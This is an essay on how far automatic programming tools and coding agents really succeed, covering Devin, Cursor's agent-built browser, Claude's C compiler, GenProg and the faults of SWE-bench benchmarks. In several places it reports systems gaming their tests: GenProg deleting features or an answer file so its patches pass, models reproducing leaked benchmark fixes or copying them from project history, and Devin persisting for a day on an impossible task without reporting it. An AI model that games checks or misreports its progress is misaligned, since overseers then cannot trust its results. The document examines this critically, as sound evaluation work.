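Answer.AI, a small research company, spent a month trying Devin on its own work and published the results in January 2025. Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded on three, failed on 14 and had inconclusive results on three. One success was moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. In one failure, the testers asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that didn't allow it, and Devin spent more than a day trying instead of reporting that it was impossible.

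Three out of 20 is 15%, close to the benchmark score. Some of that closeness is luck, because with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Still, a buyer who had ignored the video and relied on the score would have had roughly the right expectations. The testers were most troubled that they couldn't predict which tasks would work, and some that resembled their early successes failed. This makes the formula hard to apply, because it requires kinds of work that people can recognise in advance.

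These results are out of date, because newer models have long since overtaken the ones the product was built on. In a review published in late 2025, Cognition reported that customers were merging 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. It said Devin was best at tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours and had clear requirements and checkable results. It acknowledged that the agent couldn't take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement.

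The merge rate covers only the work that customers chose to give Devin, so it can rise because they get better at choosing. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of clear tasks and 20% of vague ones. If a quarter of the tasks people give it are clear, its overall success rate is 35%. If users learn from their failures and raise that share to three quarters, the rate rises to 65%, although the agent hasn't changed. Devin surely did improve in that year, because the models available to it improved a great deal, but the merge rate can't separate the two effects. Customers do benefit from learning which tasks to hand over, but someone still has to do the vague tasks they hold back.

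## Finding the human work behind the demonstration

A program can contain no human-written code and still take a lot of human work. In November 2026 Brian Yang of OpenAI told a software conference that the company's Codex agents had written all the code for the advertising product in ChatGPT. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Yang also described layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents and batched reviews of their pull requests, and compared engineers to managers.

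People can write the specification, prepare materials such as tests, steer the tool while it runs, and repair what it produces. Suppose a program would take a programmer 100 hours by hand, and an agent writes it overnight. If people spend 15 hours on the specification, 40 on preparing tests, 5 on steering and 20 on repairs, the work still takes 80 hours of their time instead of 100, a speed ratio of only 1.25. If the same tests will serve ten such projects, each project's share of the preparation drops to 4 hours, which makes the total 44 hours and the ratio about 2.3. A buyer therefore needs to know how much preparation a demonstration took and how much of it will carry over to other work.

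### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks gave a reason to expect that much of this work would remain. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and "accidental" ones, by which he meant incidental. The essence of a program is its structure of interlocking concepts, such as its data, the relationships among the data items, and its algorithms. This structure stays the same in any programming language. The accidental work is expressing it in a particular language and fitting it to a machine's speed and memory.

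In a payroll system, deciding what to pay someone who changes grade in the middle of the month is essential work, and writing that decision in Cobol or Python is accidental work. The compiler or the first test will usually reveal a mistyped variable name, but if the firm has chosen the wrong rule, a program that implements it correctly will pay the wrong amount in any language. Brooks thought the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and called syntax errors "fuzz" compared with conceptual errors.

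This argument doesn't show that people must do the essential part. It is strongest against tools that only write down the user's decisions, as most program generators did. A coding agent that can draw on employment law can propose a rule for a mid-month change of grade, often a sensible one. But the firm still has to approve the rule, and the agent can't infer from the law what bonus a manager promised the staff last spring.

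Rich and Waters had already argued against short requests in their 1988 article *Automatic Programming*, which examined five myths about the subject. They wrote that customers can't say at the start what they really want, so a project involves changing the requirements as much as implementing them. Error handling, which a short request leaves out, can also account for most of the code.

Today's agents allow a good reply based on Rich and Waters's own point. If customers find out what they want only by seeing a program, the quickest way to a specification may be to show them one, and agents can now produce one version after another cheaply. Suppose a request leaves 20 details open, and the customer would need 10 minutes to describe each, or 200 minutes in all. If an agent guesses 16 of them acceptably, and the customer takes 10 minutes to notice and correct each of the other four, the customer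 spends only 40 minutes. The agent can also ask about the details it is least sure of. But the saving depends on the customer noticing the bad guesses. A bank would spot a badly placed button on its cash machine at once, but it might not learn how the machine stored passwords until after they were stolen.

The best case for this reply comes from *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026). Claude began writing a browser for Rašić in early October 2026. He specified only which websites should work and some ground rules, such as a ban on copying code from existing browsers. He never looked at the code and made no technical decisions; when Claude asked him a technical question, he told it to do whatever it recommended. Seven weeks later, he had about 400,000 lines of browser code and another 500,000 lines of tests. He regularly used the browser to read websites, although it still struggled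 with complex web applications. The work used spare capacity on his $100-a-month subscription, but would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at Anthropic's metered prices.

Rašić did make one important management decision. In the first few days, Claude ran many agents in parallel, and they edited the same files and spent much of their time resolving conflicts. He thought the project might collapse and ordered Claude to finish one feature at a time, and the project has gone smoothly since.

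Claude also had an unusually good reference. It could write a test page, open it in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and copy the behaviour it saw. On a page from the BBC's site, it placed all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium put them. Rašić could keep his request short because Chromium's behaviour supplied thousands of details he never mentioned. A firm that wants something new usually has no such reference, though one replacing an old system may.

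### Two assistants of the 1980s

In *The Programmer's Apprentice*, Waters (1982) was open about how much the MIT project of the same name, which produced KBEmacs, left to people. He placed the system midway between a better method of programming and automatic programming. Programmers would do the hard parts of design and implementation, and the system would help where it could.

In *The Programmer's Apprentice* (1985), Waters documented a session with KBEmacs and reported that the system could handle Ada and Lisp programs of realistic size. The programmer's commands for combining its stored fragments could be as little as a tenth of the length of the finished program.

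The missing nine tenths came largely from the library. Waters (1981) explained in *A Knowledge-Based Program Editor* that much of the system's power came from letting programmers build with fragments it already held. Somebody had to write each fragment first, and the user had to know which ones existed, which suited the job and how to fit them together. A user who knew all that had already designed most of the program. The library also held only a few dozen fragments, so the right one would often have been missing.

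KBEmacs did not reach routine use. Waters called it a demonstration system and admitted that it was neither fast nor robust enough to be more. The project had also hoped to record why programmers made each design choice, so that others could later change the software safely. *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice Again*, which returned to the idea in 2015, called this a "burdensome and thankless task" because programmers have to stop programming to explain their choices. Coding agents have since made it much less work because they can write such notes as they program.

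The US Air Force's Knowledge-Based Software Assistant (KBSA) began with the question of whether an expert system could diagnose faults in software. The Air Force's research centre in Rome, New York, considered the idea after expert systems for diagnosis had started to prove practical. White and Hoebel recalled in *Summary of KBSA-5* that the centre concluded it was impossible because people had written down too little formal knowledge about software. By contrast, an expert system such as XCON, which configured computer orders, could draw on rules that specialists already knew.

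The Air Force then commissioned a different plan, *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham and colleagues, 1983), which proposed that maintainers stop editing finished code. If a tax rule changed, they would change the specification and derive the program from it again. Users first needed a specification precise enough for a machine to work from, so they had to do the essential work before the assistant could take over any of the accidental work. *A knowledge-based approach to software development* promised "orders of magnitude improvement" in productivity and quality.

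The best-documented trial was much narrower than that promise. In *An empirical evaluation of KBSA technology*, Sasso and Banner (1995) tested a demonstration version called the Concept Demo. They found that one of its main features, which could make a set of standard, connected changes to a specification in a single step, significantly improved productivity and quality. But they measured only specification development, so the gain for a whole project would have been smaller. They worked for Andersen Consulting, which was then under contract to build the next version.

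That contract ended in July 1997, fifteen years after the research began. The result was still a development model, as the title of the final report indicates (Faris, Benner and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge-Based Software Assistant Advanced Development Model (KBSA/ADM)*), and KBSA did not become an everyday tool either.

### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding start-up Cursor, announced on X that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". The agents had run for a week without human intervention. The post got over six million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

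*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's own account by Lin, the engineer who ran the project, reported that the browser had over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. It gave no price but mentioned trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Even at an illustrative ten cents per million tokens, each trillion would cost $100,000.

The week of running came after about two months of human work. Wilson Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that he had begun the browser as a personal project in November. When he first ran many agents together, they claimed tasks by locking entries in a shared file, but they held the locks for so long that twenty agents got as much done as two or three. When he tried a scheme without locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks. Lin then made some agents planners, which created tasks, and others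 workers, which carried them out, while a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to go on. The wording of the instructions also took extensive experiments. Once he started a run after this work, he could not steer it, only stop it, so Truell's statement about the week may well be accurate, though it leaves out the preparation.

The agents also had plenty of existing material. Lin's project included the published standards for the web, and he taught the agents to compare screenshots of their pages with a reference image. They used the Taffy library for some of the page layout, and parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine. The JavaScript engine began as a copy of an earlier project of Lin's. Lin had never told the agents which parts they had to write themselves, and they chose almost all the libraries. "From scratch" was therefore too strong a description. But the agents had written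 much of the layout and drawing code, so some critics exaggerated when they called the browser little more than Servo and a few libraries glued together.

Outsiders who tried the browser first had trouble building it. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported getting 34 compilation errors and finding no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 commits. Cursor had supplied no build instructions. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that his system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and he merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build.

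On 19 January the programmer Simon Willison followed the new instructions and got a working window. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Lin's post, Willison (2026) reported that Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly correct, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. JavaScript was off because one of the agents had disabled it while others were still working on the engine.

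It remains unclear who repaired the build. A commenter asked wilsonzlin whether it was an agent acting unprompted, an agent following his instructions, or a person. Other commenters found signs that Cursor's agent was at least involved, along with several changes of user name in the commit history. Commit histories are poor evidence on this point. *Between the Commits* (2026) explains that if an agent fixes its own error before committing, the history shows neither the error nor the fix, so its researchers examined transcripts of the agent's sessions. Cursor could have shown who repaired the build by publishing the transcript of the repair.

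Specialists thought poorly of the code. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, accepted that the agents had done more than connect existing parts, but called the result "a uniquely bad design". Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that the browser worked at all, but he told The Register that Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, did much more with about a million lines each (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*).

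Cursor replied that it had built the browser for research and never meant outsiders to use it. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin said that the agents had made the "vast majority" of the commits and that the company had expected imperfections. Lin cared mainly about coordinating agents and used the browser as a test, so this is a fair defence of the experiment, but it is a weaker one of Truell's announcement, because most readers couldn't have known how little "kind of works" might mean.

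The critic known as embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent, guiding it for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reported that it displayed pages with 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries, while Cursor's browser had by then reached roughly 1.6 million lines. The smaller browser relied on the operating system to draw text and images, and it was built to do less. Even so, one person's guidance over a few days seems to have greatly reduced the code and computing needed.

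### Two C compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and its makers can test it on the many programs that already exist. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 Claude agents had written a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini reported that the compiler could build a bootable version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried.

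Carlini specified some of the design himself, but he spent most of his effort on the agents' surroundings. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to check the compiler on real software, watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built a system that stopped them from committing such changes. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. The $20,000 did not cover his time or his earlier attempts at the same project with weaker models.

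Carlini's most ingenious contribution was a way to divide the work when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established open-source compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

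Carlini needed a finished C compiler, GCC, to do this. The agents had no internet access and didn't use GCC's code, although the model's training data very probably included open-source compilers. But they could, in effect, use GCC to check whether each file was right, and a new kind of software has no such reference.

Carlini published the limitations along with the results. On ordinary PC processors, the compiler still called GCC for an early stage of starting Linux, because Claude's version of that code was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. In the demonstration video, he used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations were all turned off. New features and fixes often broke features that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to remove several of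 these limitations but did not fully succeed.

Outside engineers were more favourable about the C compiler than they had been about Cursor's browser. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In the online discussion *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, an engineer who had spent nearly a decade at Google getting another compiler to build Linux was struck by how little the agents had needed, and added that the next question was whether the generated code was correct. Reading the compiler's source can't settle that, and neither can booting Linux successfully, which tests only some of what a compiler has to do.

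A later compiler, built by August 2026, is better documented than Carlini's. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote about 220,000 lines in 123 hours. Using the model cost $44.38, about 1/450 of Carlini's bill, but the two compilers don't do the same job. The later one was for x86 processors only, and its makers checked it on programs much smaller than the Linux kernel, such as the database SQLite.

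Huang and colleagues also report what people supplied. Before the run, they specified the version of C, the target processors, the commands the compiler had to accept, the outside test suites, and limits on the agents' behaviour. During the run, they set milestones and started a second phase. They supplied no compiler code or folder layout.

The compiler passed all 220 cases in one suite and 32 of 36 in another. They also tried it on 100 C programs made by Csmith, a random generator, and compared its behaviour with that of Clang, another established compiler. At first 61 programs passed. After the agents made repairs, 93 passed, and the other seven ran out of time under both compilers. The agents had been repairing failures on these same 100 programs, so the 93% probably overstates how well the compiler would do on new ones.

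The model's tokens cost $44, which could be less than an hour of a compiler engineer's time, so almost all the cost of a project like this is human labor. The published price leaves out the weeks or months spent building the agents' framework and the much longer work behind the test suites.

At least the repair work is moving from people to machines. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes a system that finds defects in a compiler and has an agent fix them. An agent also wrote all of that compiler, under a developer's supervision. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents found and repaired many defects without further guidance, but not always in one pass, so someone still had to decide how many rounds were enough. In one program, the agents fixed a leak of system resources, found three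 more cases in the next round, and found the last case two rounds after that.

### Hidden inputs to ask about

Before crediting a tool with a program, a buyer can put these questions to its makers:

- Who wrote the specification, and how many of its details came from published standards or an existing program?
- Which tests, libraries and reference programs did the tool have, and does the buyer have anything equivalent?
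- How many earlier attempts failed, and what did people change after each one?
- How many hours did people spend on instructions, tests and the system that ran the tool, and will that work serve the next project?
- Did anyone narrow the problem first? GenProg's users, for instance, had to tell it which file to patch.
- Could people intervene during the run, and is there a full transcript showing whether they did?
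- Who decided that the program was finished, and can an outsider build that exact version from the published instructions?
- Who has repaired it since, and did an agent find those faults or did a person point them out?
- Does the quoted price include staff time, computers and failed runs, or only the charge for the model?

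## Checking what counted as a correct program

Most success rates in automatic programming are based on the number of programs that passed a set of tests. A program that passes is plausible but not necessarily correct, and a system that tries many programs can easily find an incorrect one that passes.

Suppose a system can generate a million different programs for a job, of which ten are correct and another 190 are wrong but pass the tests. If the system tries them in random order and stops at the first one that passes, it has a 5% chance of choosing a correct program. More tests would improve that chance by eliminating some of the 190, but they can't increase the number of correct programs the system can generate. If none of the million is correct, any program that passes is wrong, and a perfect set of tests would reject them all.

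### Genetic programming step by step

In a run of genetic programming small enough to check by hand, the user wants a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. The formula may use the input x, whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication.

1. **Population.** The computer makes up random formulas, including x + 1, x × x and 7 − x.
2. **Fitness.** It tries each formula on the three inputs and adds up the errors. The totals are 11 for x + 1, 6 for x × x and 13 for 7 − x.
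3. **Selection.** It keeps the two formulas with the smallest errors and drops 7 − x.
4. **Crossover.** It moves a part of one formula into another. Putting x × x in place of the x in x + 1 gives x × x + 1, which has an error of 3.
5. **Mutation.** It changes a piece at random. Turning the 1 into an x gives x × x + x, which has no error, and the run stops.

A real run may keep thousands of programs in each generation, and most of the swaps and changes make a program worse. The search still makes progress because selection keeps the few that help.

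If the user had supplied only the first test, turning 1 into 2, the run would have stopped at once with x + 1. A wrong formula can also pass all three tests. For example, x × x + x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes them but turns 4 into 26 instead of 20.

The run also needed scores that improved gradually. If the computer had recorded only whether a formula got all three answers right, x × x + 1 would have scored the same as 7 − x, so selection would not have favored it.

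Koza called the best results of genetic programming "human-competitive", meaning that a person would get credit for producing them, for instance because they matched a patented circuit. Circuits suit the method well because a simulator can measure which frequencies a filter lets through, and that is most of what an engineer wants from a filter. Nobody has such a complete measure for payroll software, so even if a circuit deserves the label, we can't conclude much about how well the method would write payroll software.

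The label "human-competitive" later became the name of a yearly award, which Forrest, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues entered in 2012 with GenProg, their system for repairing bugs. *Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* compared GenProg's cost with the bounties of $20 to over $3,000 that companies were paying outsiders for patches. One company's bounty scheme had brought in 200 reports, including 125 about spelling or style and one about a major fault. GenProg looked cheap in comparison, provided its patches actually fixed the bugs.

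### GenProg's 105 bugs

GenProg repairs C programs. The user supplies the faulty program and its tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The first population consists of altered copies of that program. Mutation deletes a statement, or copies or moves one from elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that the program already contains the code needed for the repair. Crossover combines the changes in two copies, and a copy's fitness depends on which tests it passes. Once a copy passes them all, GenProg removes every change that isn't needed to pass the tests and presents the rest as a patch (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, *GenProg*).

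Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues made the best-known claim for the system, that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each, in the subtitle of *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). The bugs came from large, widely used programs with about five million lines of code and more than 10,000 tests in total. This was a much harder trial than the toy problems common in the field.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT downloaded the patches and ran them again (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015). They also checked two related systems. RSRepair tries similar changes at random, and AE skips changes it can tell are equivalent to ones it has already tried. They added their own system, Kali.

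| System | Bugs attempted | Reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | none before this study | 27 | 3 |

Errors in the scoring caused the fall from 55 to 18. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, which is 0 if nothing went wrong. In the tests for the programming language PHP, GenProg checked only half of the number it got back, and that half could be 0 after a crash, so it accepted some patches that made PHP crash. It also ran the test script with the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could make the script report success when a test had failed. GenProg's creators had reported repairs for 28 PHP bugs, but only five had a patch that passed.

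Of the 78 test scripts for LibTIFF, an image-handling library, 73 checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0 and did not check the image it produced. As a result, 137 of the 155 LibTIFF patches that GenProg accepted gave wrong output even on the inputs used in the tests. GenProg's creators had apparently inherited these scripts from LibTIFF's developers.

The count fell from 18 to two because the patches for the other 16 bugs passed properly run tests but were still wrong. GenProg had produced 110 passing patches for the 18 bugs, and 104 of them had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. After one patch, the compression program gzip could no longer decompress non-empty files.

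Some of the deletions were dangerous. LibTIFF had a check for numbers too large for the space reserved for them, but a coding mistake made it reject a harmless case. The tests included that case but no dangerous one, so a patch that removed the whole check passed. The patch also reopened an old security hole that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. A developer with the same tests would probably have corrected the check, because they would know what it was for.

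Qi and colleagues built Kali to find out how much deletion alone could achieve. Kali can force a condition to be always true or always false, make a function return early, or remove a statement. With only these changes, and without a person telling it which file to patch, it did at least as well as the three more elaborate systems. Its three correct patches were for bugs that were properly fixed by removing code. Qi and colleagues thought Kali's wrong patches could still show a programmer where to look, but they did not recommend it as a way of fixing bugs.

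They also checked whether better tests would help. They corrected the scoring, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced no patches. A likely reason is that the right patch was usually not among the changes GenProg could make. The changes that another repair system, SPR, could make included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could make only three of those patches.

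The scoring also gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the unrepaired program was already one test short of a perfect score, with no intermediate scores. This is like repeating the formula example with all-or-nothing marking. *Automated Program Repair*, a set of lecture slides by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, reports that about 99% of candidate patches had identical test results. In those conditions an evolutionary search is not much better than guessing, and RSRepair's makers reported that random search found patches faster.

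The critics had a stake in this, because their MIT group had also developed SPR and Prophet. Prophet learned from human patches and correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs. But for every patch the critics called wrong, they published an input on which it failed. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did. GenProg had produced only two correct patches, so it fixed at most 2 of the 69 real bugs, or about 3%.

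GenProg's creators deserve credit for publishing their patches and scoring code, which made the check possible. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for the patches made by PAR, another prominent repair system, but never obtained them, so they could not check PAR's reported results in the same way.

### What GenProg's creators said, and where repair tools ended up

Weimer openly describes three examples of the problem in his slides. In an early trial on a small web server, GenProg had five tests and one bug to fix, a security hole in the feature that receives data from visitors, and it removed the feature. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair, so better tests sometimes help. When another laboratory used GenProg to repair a sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's version passed by producing no output. In a third case, the tests compared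 a program's output with a file of trusted answers, and GenProg deleted the file and output nothing.

The slides also describe the PHP scoring error and a patched program that sent its developers so much email that Amazon, which hosted it, warned them about spam. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) summed up the experience in the title of an award lecture, *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

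Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues defended GenProg more formally in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They wrote that it mattered mainly as an existence proof that a machine could generate useful patches for real programs. They accepted that tests are only a partial specification, but argued that comparing every patch with the developer's fix is probably too strict. In the directory server OpenLDAP, for instance, GenProg stopped an attack by deleting a faulty loop. This limited one kind of tag to 127 values, but OpenLDAP defines only 30, so in practice the server behaved as it did with the official fix.

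They also defended some harmful deletions. In one experiment, they had GenProg repair a security hole in a web server's PHP software, and replayed 12,000 past PHP requests. The repair closed the hole but disabled part of a text-replacement function. The share of replies that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a server is under attack and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used function may well be better than leaving the hole open.

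These are good arguments about particular patches, but they don't justify the figure of 55. Qi and colleagues did not mark a patch wrong merely for differing from the developer's version, and the 2025 article does not dispute their counts. Two correct repairs show that the tool can work, but a manager deciding whether to rely on it needed the success rate, and the published rate was more than 25 times too high.

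Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2018) call a patch that passes its tests "test-suite adequate" to distinguish it from a correct one. Companies that adopted automatic repair dealt with the difference by having people check the patches. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun describe deployments at Facebook (SapFix and Getafix) and Bloomberg in which the software suggests a patch and a developer decides what to do with it. These tools became part of daily work at large companies and so got much further into practical use than KBEmacs and KBSA, but that doesn't establish how often their patches were correct.

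A tool can be useful even if most of its patches are wrong, as long as a person checks them. If one suggestion in five is correct, each takes 5 minutes to judge, and a correct one saves 40 minutes, then judging five suggestions takes 25 minutes and saves 40. This works only if developers recognise the bad ones. Eladawy and colleagues tested how suggestions affected 40 developers, and Le Goues and colleagues report that correct patches greatly improved the odds of fixing a bug. Incorrect patches that passed the tests lowered the odds, though by less than correct patches raised them.

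### SWE-bench Verified and the people who would merge the code

Coding agents choose their changes much better than GenProg did, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of code what a sensible repair looks like. Researchers still mostly score the agents as they scored GenProg, by running tests.

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind Devin's launch score, dates from 2023 and uses resolved issues from 12 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests. Some of them fail until the issue is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. In August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024). Software developers had examined 1,699 of the problems, with three developers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. For the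 next year and a half, companies routinely quoted scores on these 500 when they launched a model.

In March 2026 METR published a study of how many of the passing patches a project would accept. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

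Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

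The maintainers rejected many patches over style, but they rejected others because the patch broke something else or didn't fix the issue. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the models' scores under it were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

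The comparison with the human patches is unfair to the models because those patches were final versions, often revised after reviewers' comments, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. In ordinary use, a developer would comment on a bad patch and often get a good one from the model. However, METR also made the comparison easier for the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally insist on having tests.

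The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the 24-point gap can't be applied to the agents on sale at the end of 2026. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance across all five models, but only 4 points a year faster, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

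### Tests that reject good work, and answers that leak

METR's study concerns tests that are too lenient. Tests can also be too strict, and the two errors partly cancel:

score = correct share × (1 − share of correct work rejected) + wrong share × share of wrong work accepted

Suppose a benchmark rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 25% of wrong ones. A tool that is right 30% of the time will score 44.5%, with 27% from correct solutions and 17.5% from wrong ones. A tool that is right 90% of the time will score 83.5%, with 81% from correct solutions and 2.5% from wrong ones. The benchmark therefore overrates the weak tool by 14.5 points and underrates the strong one by 6.5. As tools improve, wrongly rejected solutions distort the scores more, and wrongly accepted ones distort them less.

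By early 2026 the best models were at that end of the scale, and OpenAI abandoned the benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

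The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem, from the Python code checker pylint, was to include type information in diagrams. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

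About 82 of the full 500 problems are faulty. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The faulty problems would then account for most of the remaining gap to 100%. This is consistent with METR's finding that the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would accept in only one of 27 issues. A problem can have unfair tests while the patches that fail them are also bad, and with only 27 issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 19%.

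Some models could reproduce details that the problem descriptions left out. The issues and their fixes are public, and language models learn from public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. A solution to one of them, from the web framework Django, had to include an option called edit_only, though the description didn't require it. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could recite details of some official fixes. Gemini produced one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's identification code.

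A model that can recite a few answers hasn't necessarily memorised them all, and it might have solved those problems without seeing the answers. However, OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, an advantage they wouldn't have on a buyer's private code. The leak therefore makes it hard to tell how much of a rising score reflects better programming.

Answers can also leak during the test. A project's saved history contains the human fix, and an agent that can search the history may copy it. The research group Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks access to the internet, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also improved the software around the models in February 2026, and scores for the same models rose significantly. Two published scores are comparable only if the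 testers used similar setups.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged people not to switch. It reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with Claude, that found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One problem required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address. Another test came from a project that had confused "is one of" with "is not one of" and later corrected the mistake. The benchmark kept the mistaken version, so an agent had to reproduce the mistake to pass.

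OpenAI came to a similar view within five months. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public problems. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious ones. After agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. A separate review by five engineers per problem judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, in The Stack, dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

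Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 30% of problems found to be broken had all been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed many of them. They could have done so because the tests were too lenient or because they copied the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models took the solutions from the projects' histories.

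When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 on the overall index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on Artificial Analysis's other tests. OpenAI thus had a commercial reason to welcome the end of SWE-Bench Pro, but the outside audit in February makes it unlikely that the company invented the faults.

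### The benchmark now in use

By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* ranked coding agents mainly on three equally weighted benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.1 consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of technical questions about code, and FrontierCode 2.0 replaces SWE-bench Verified.

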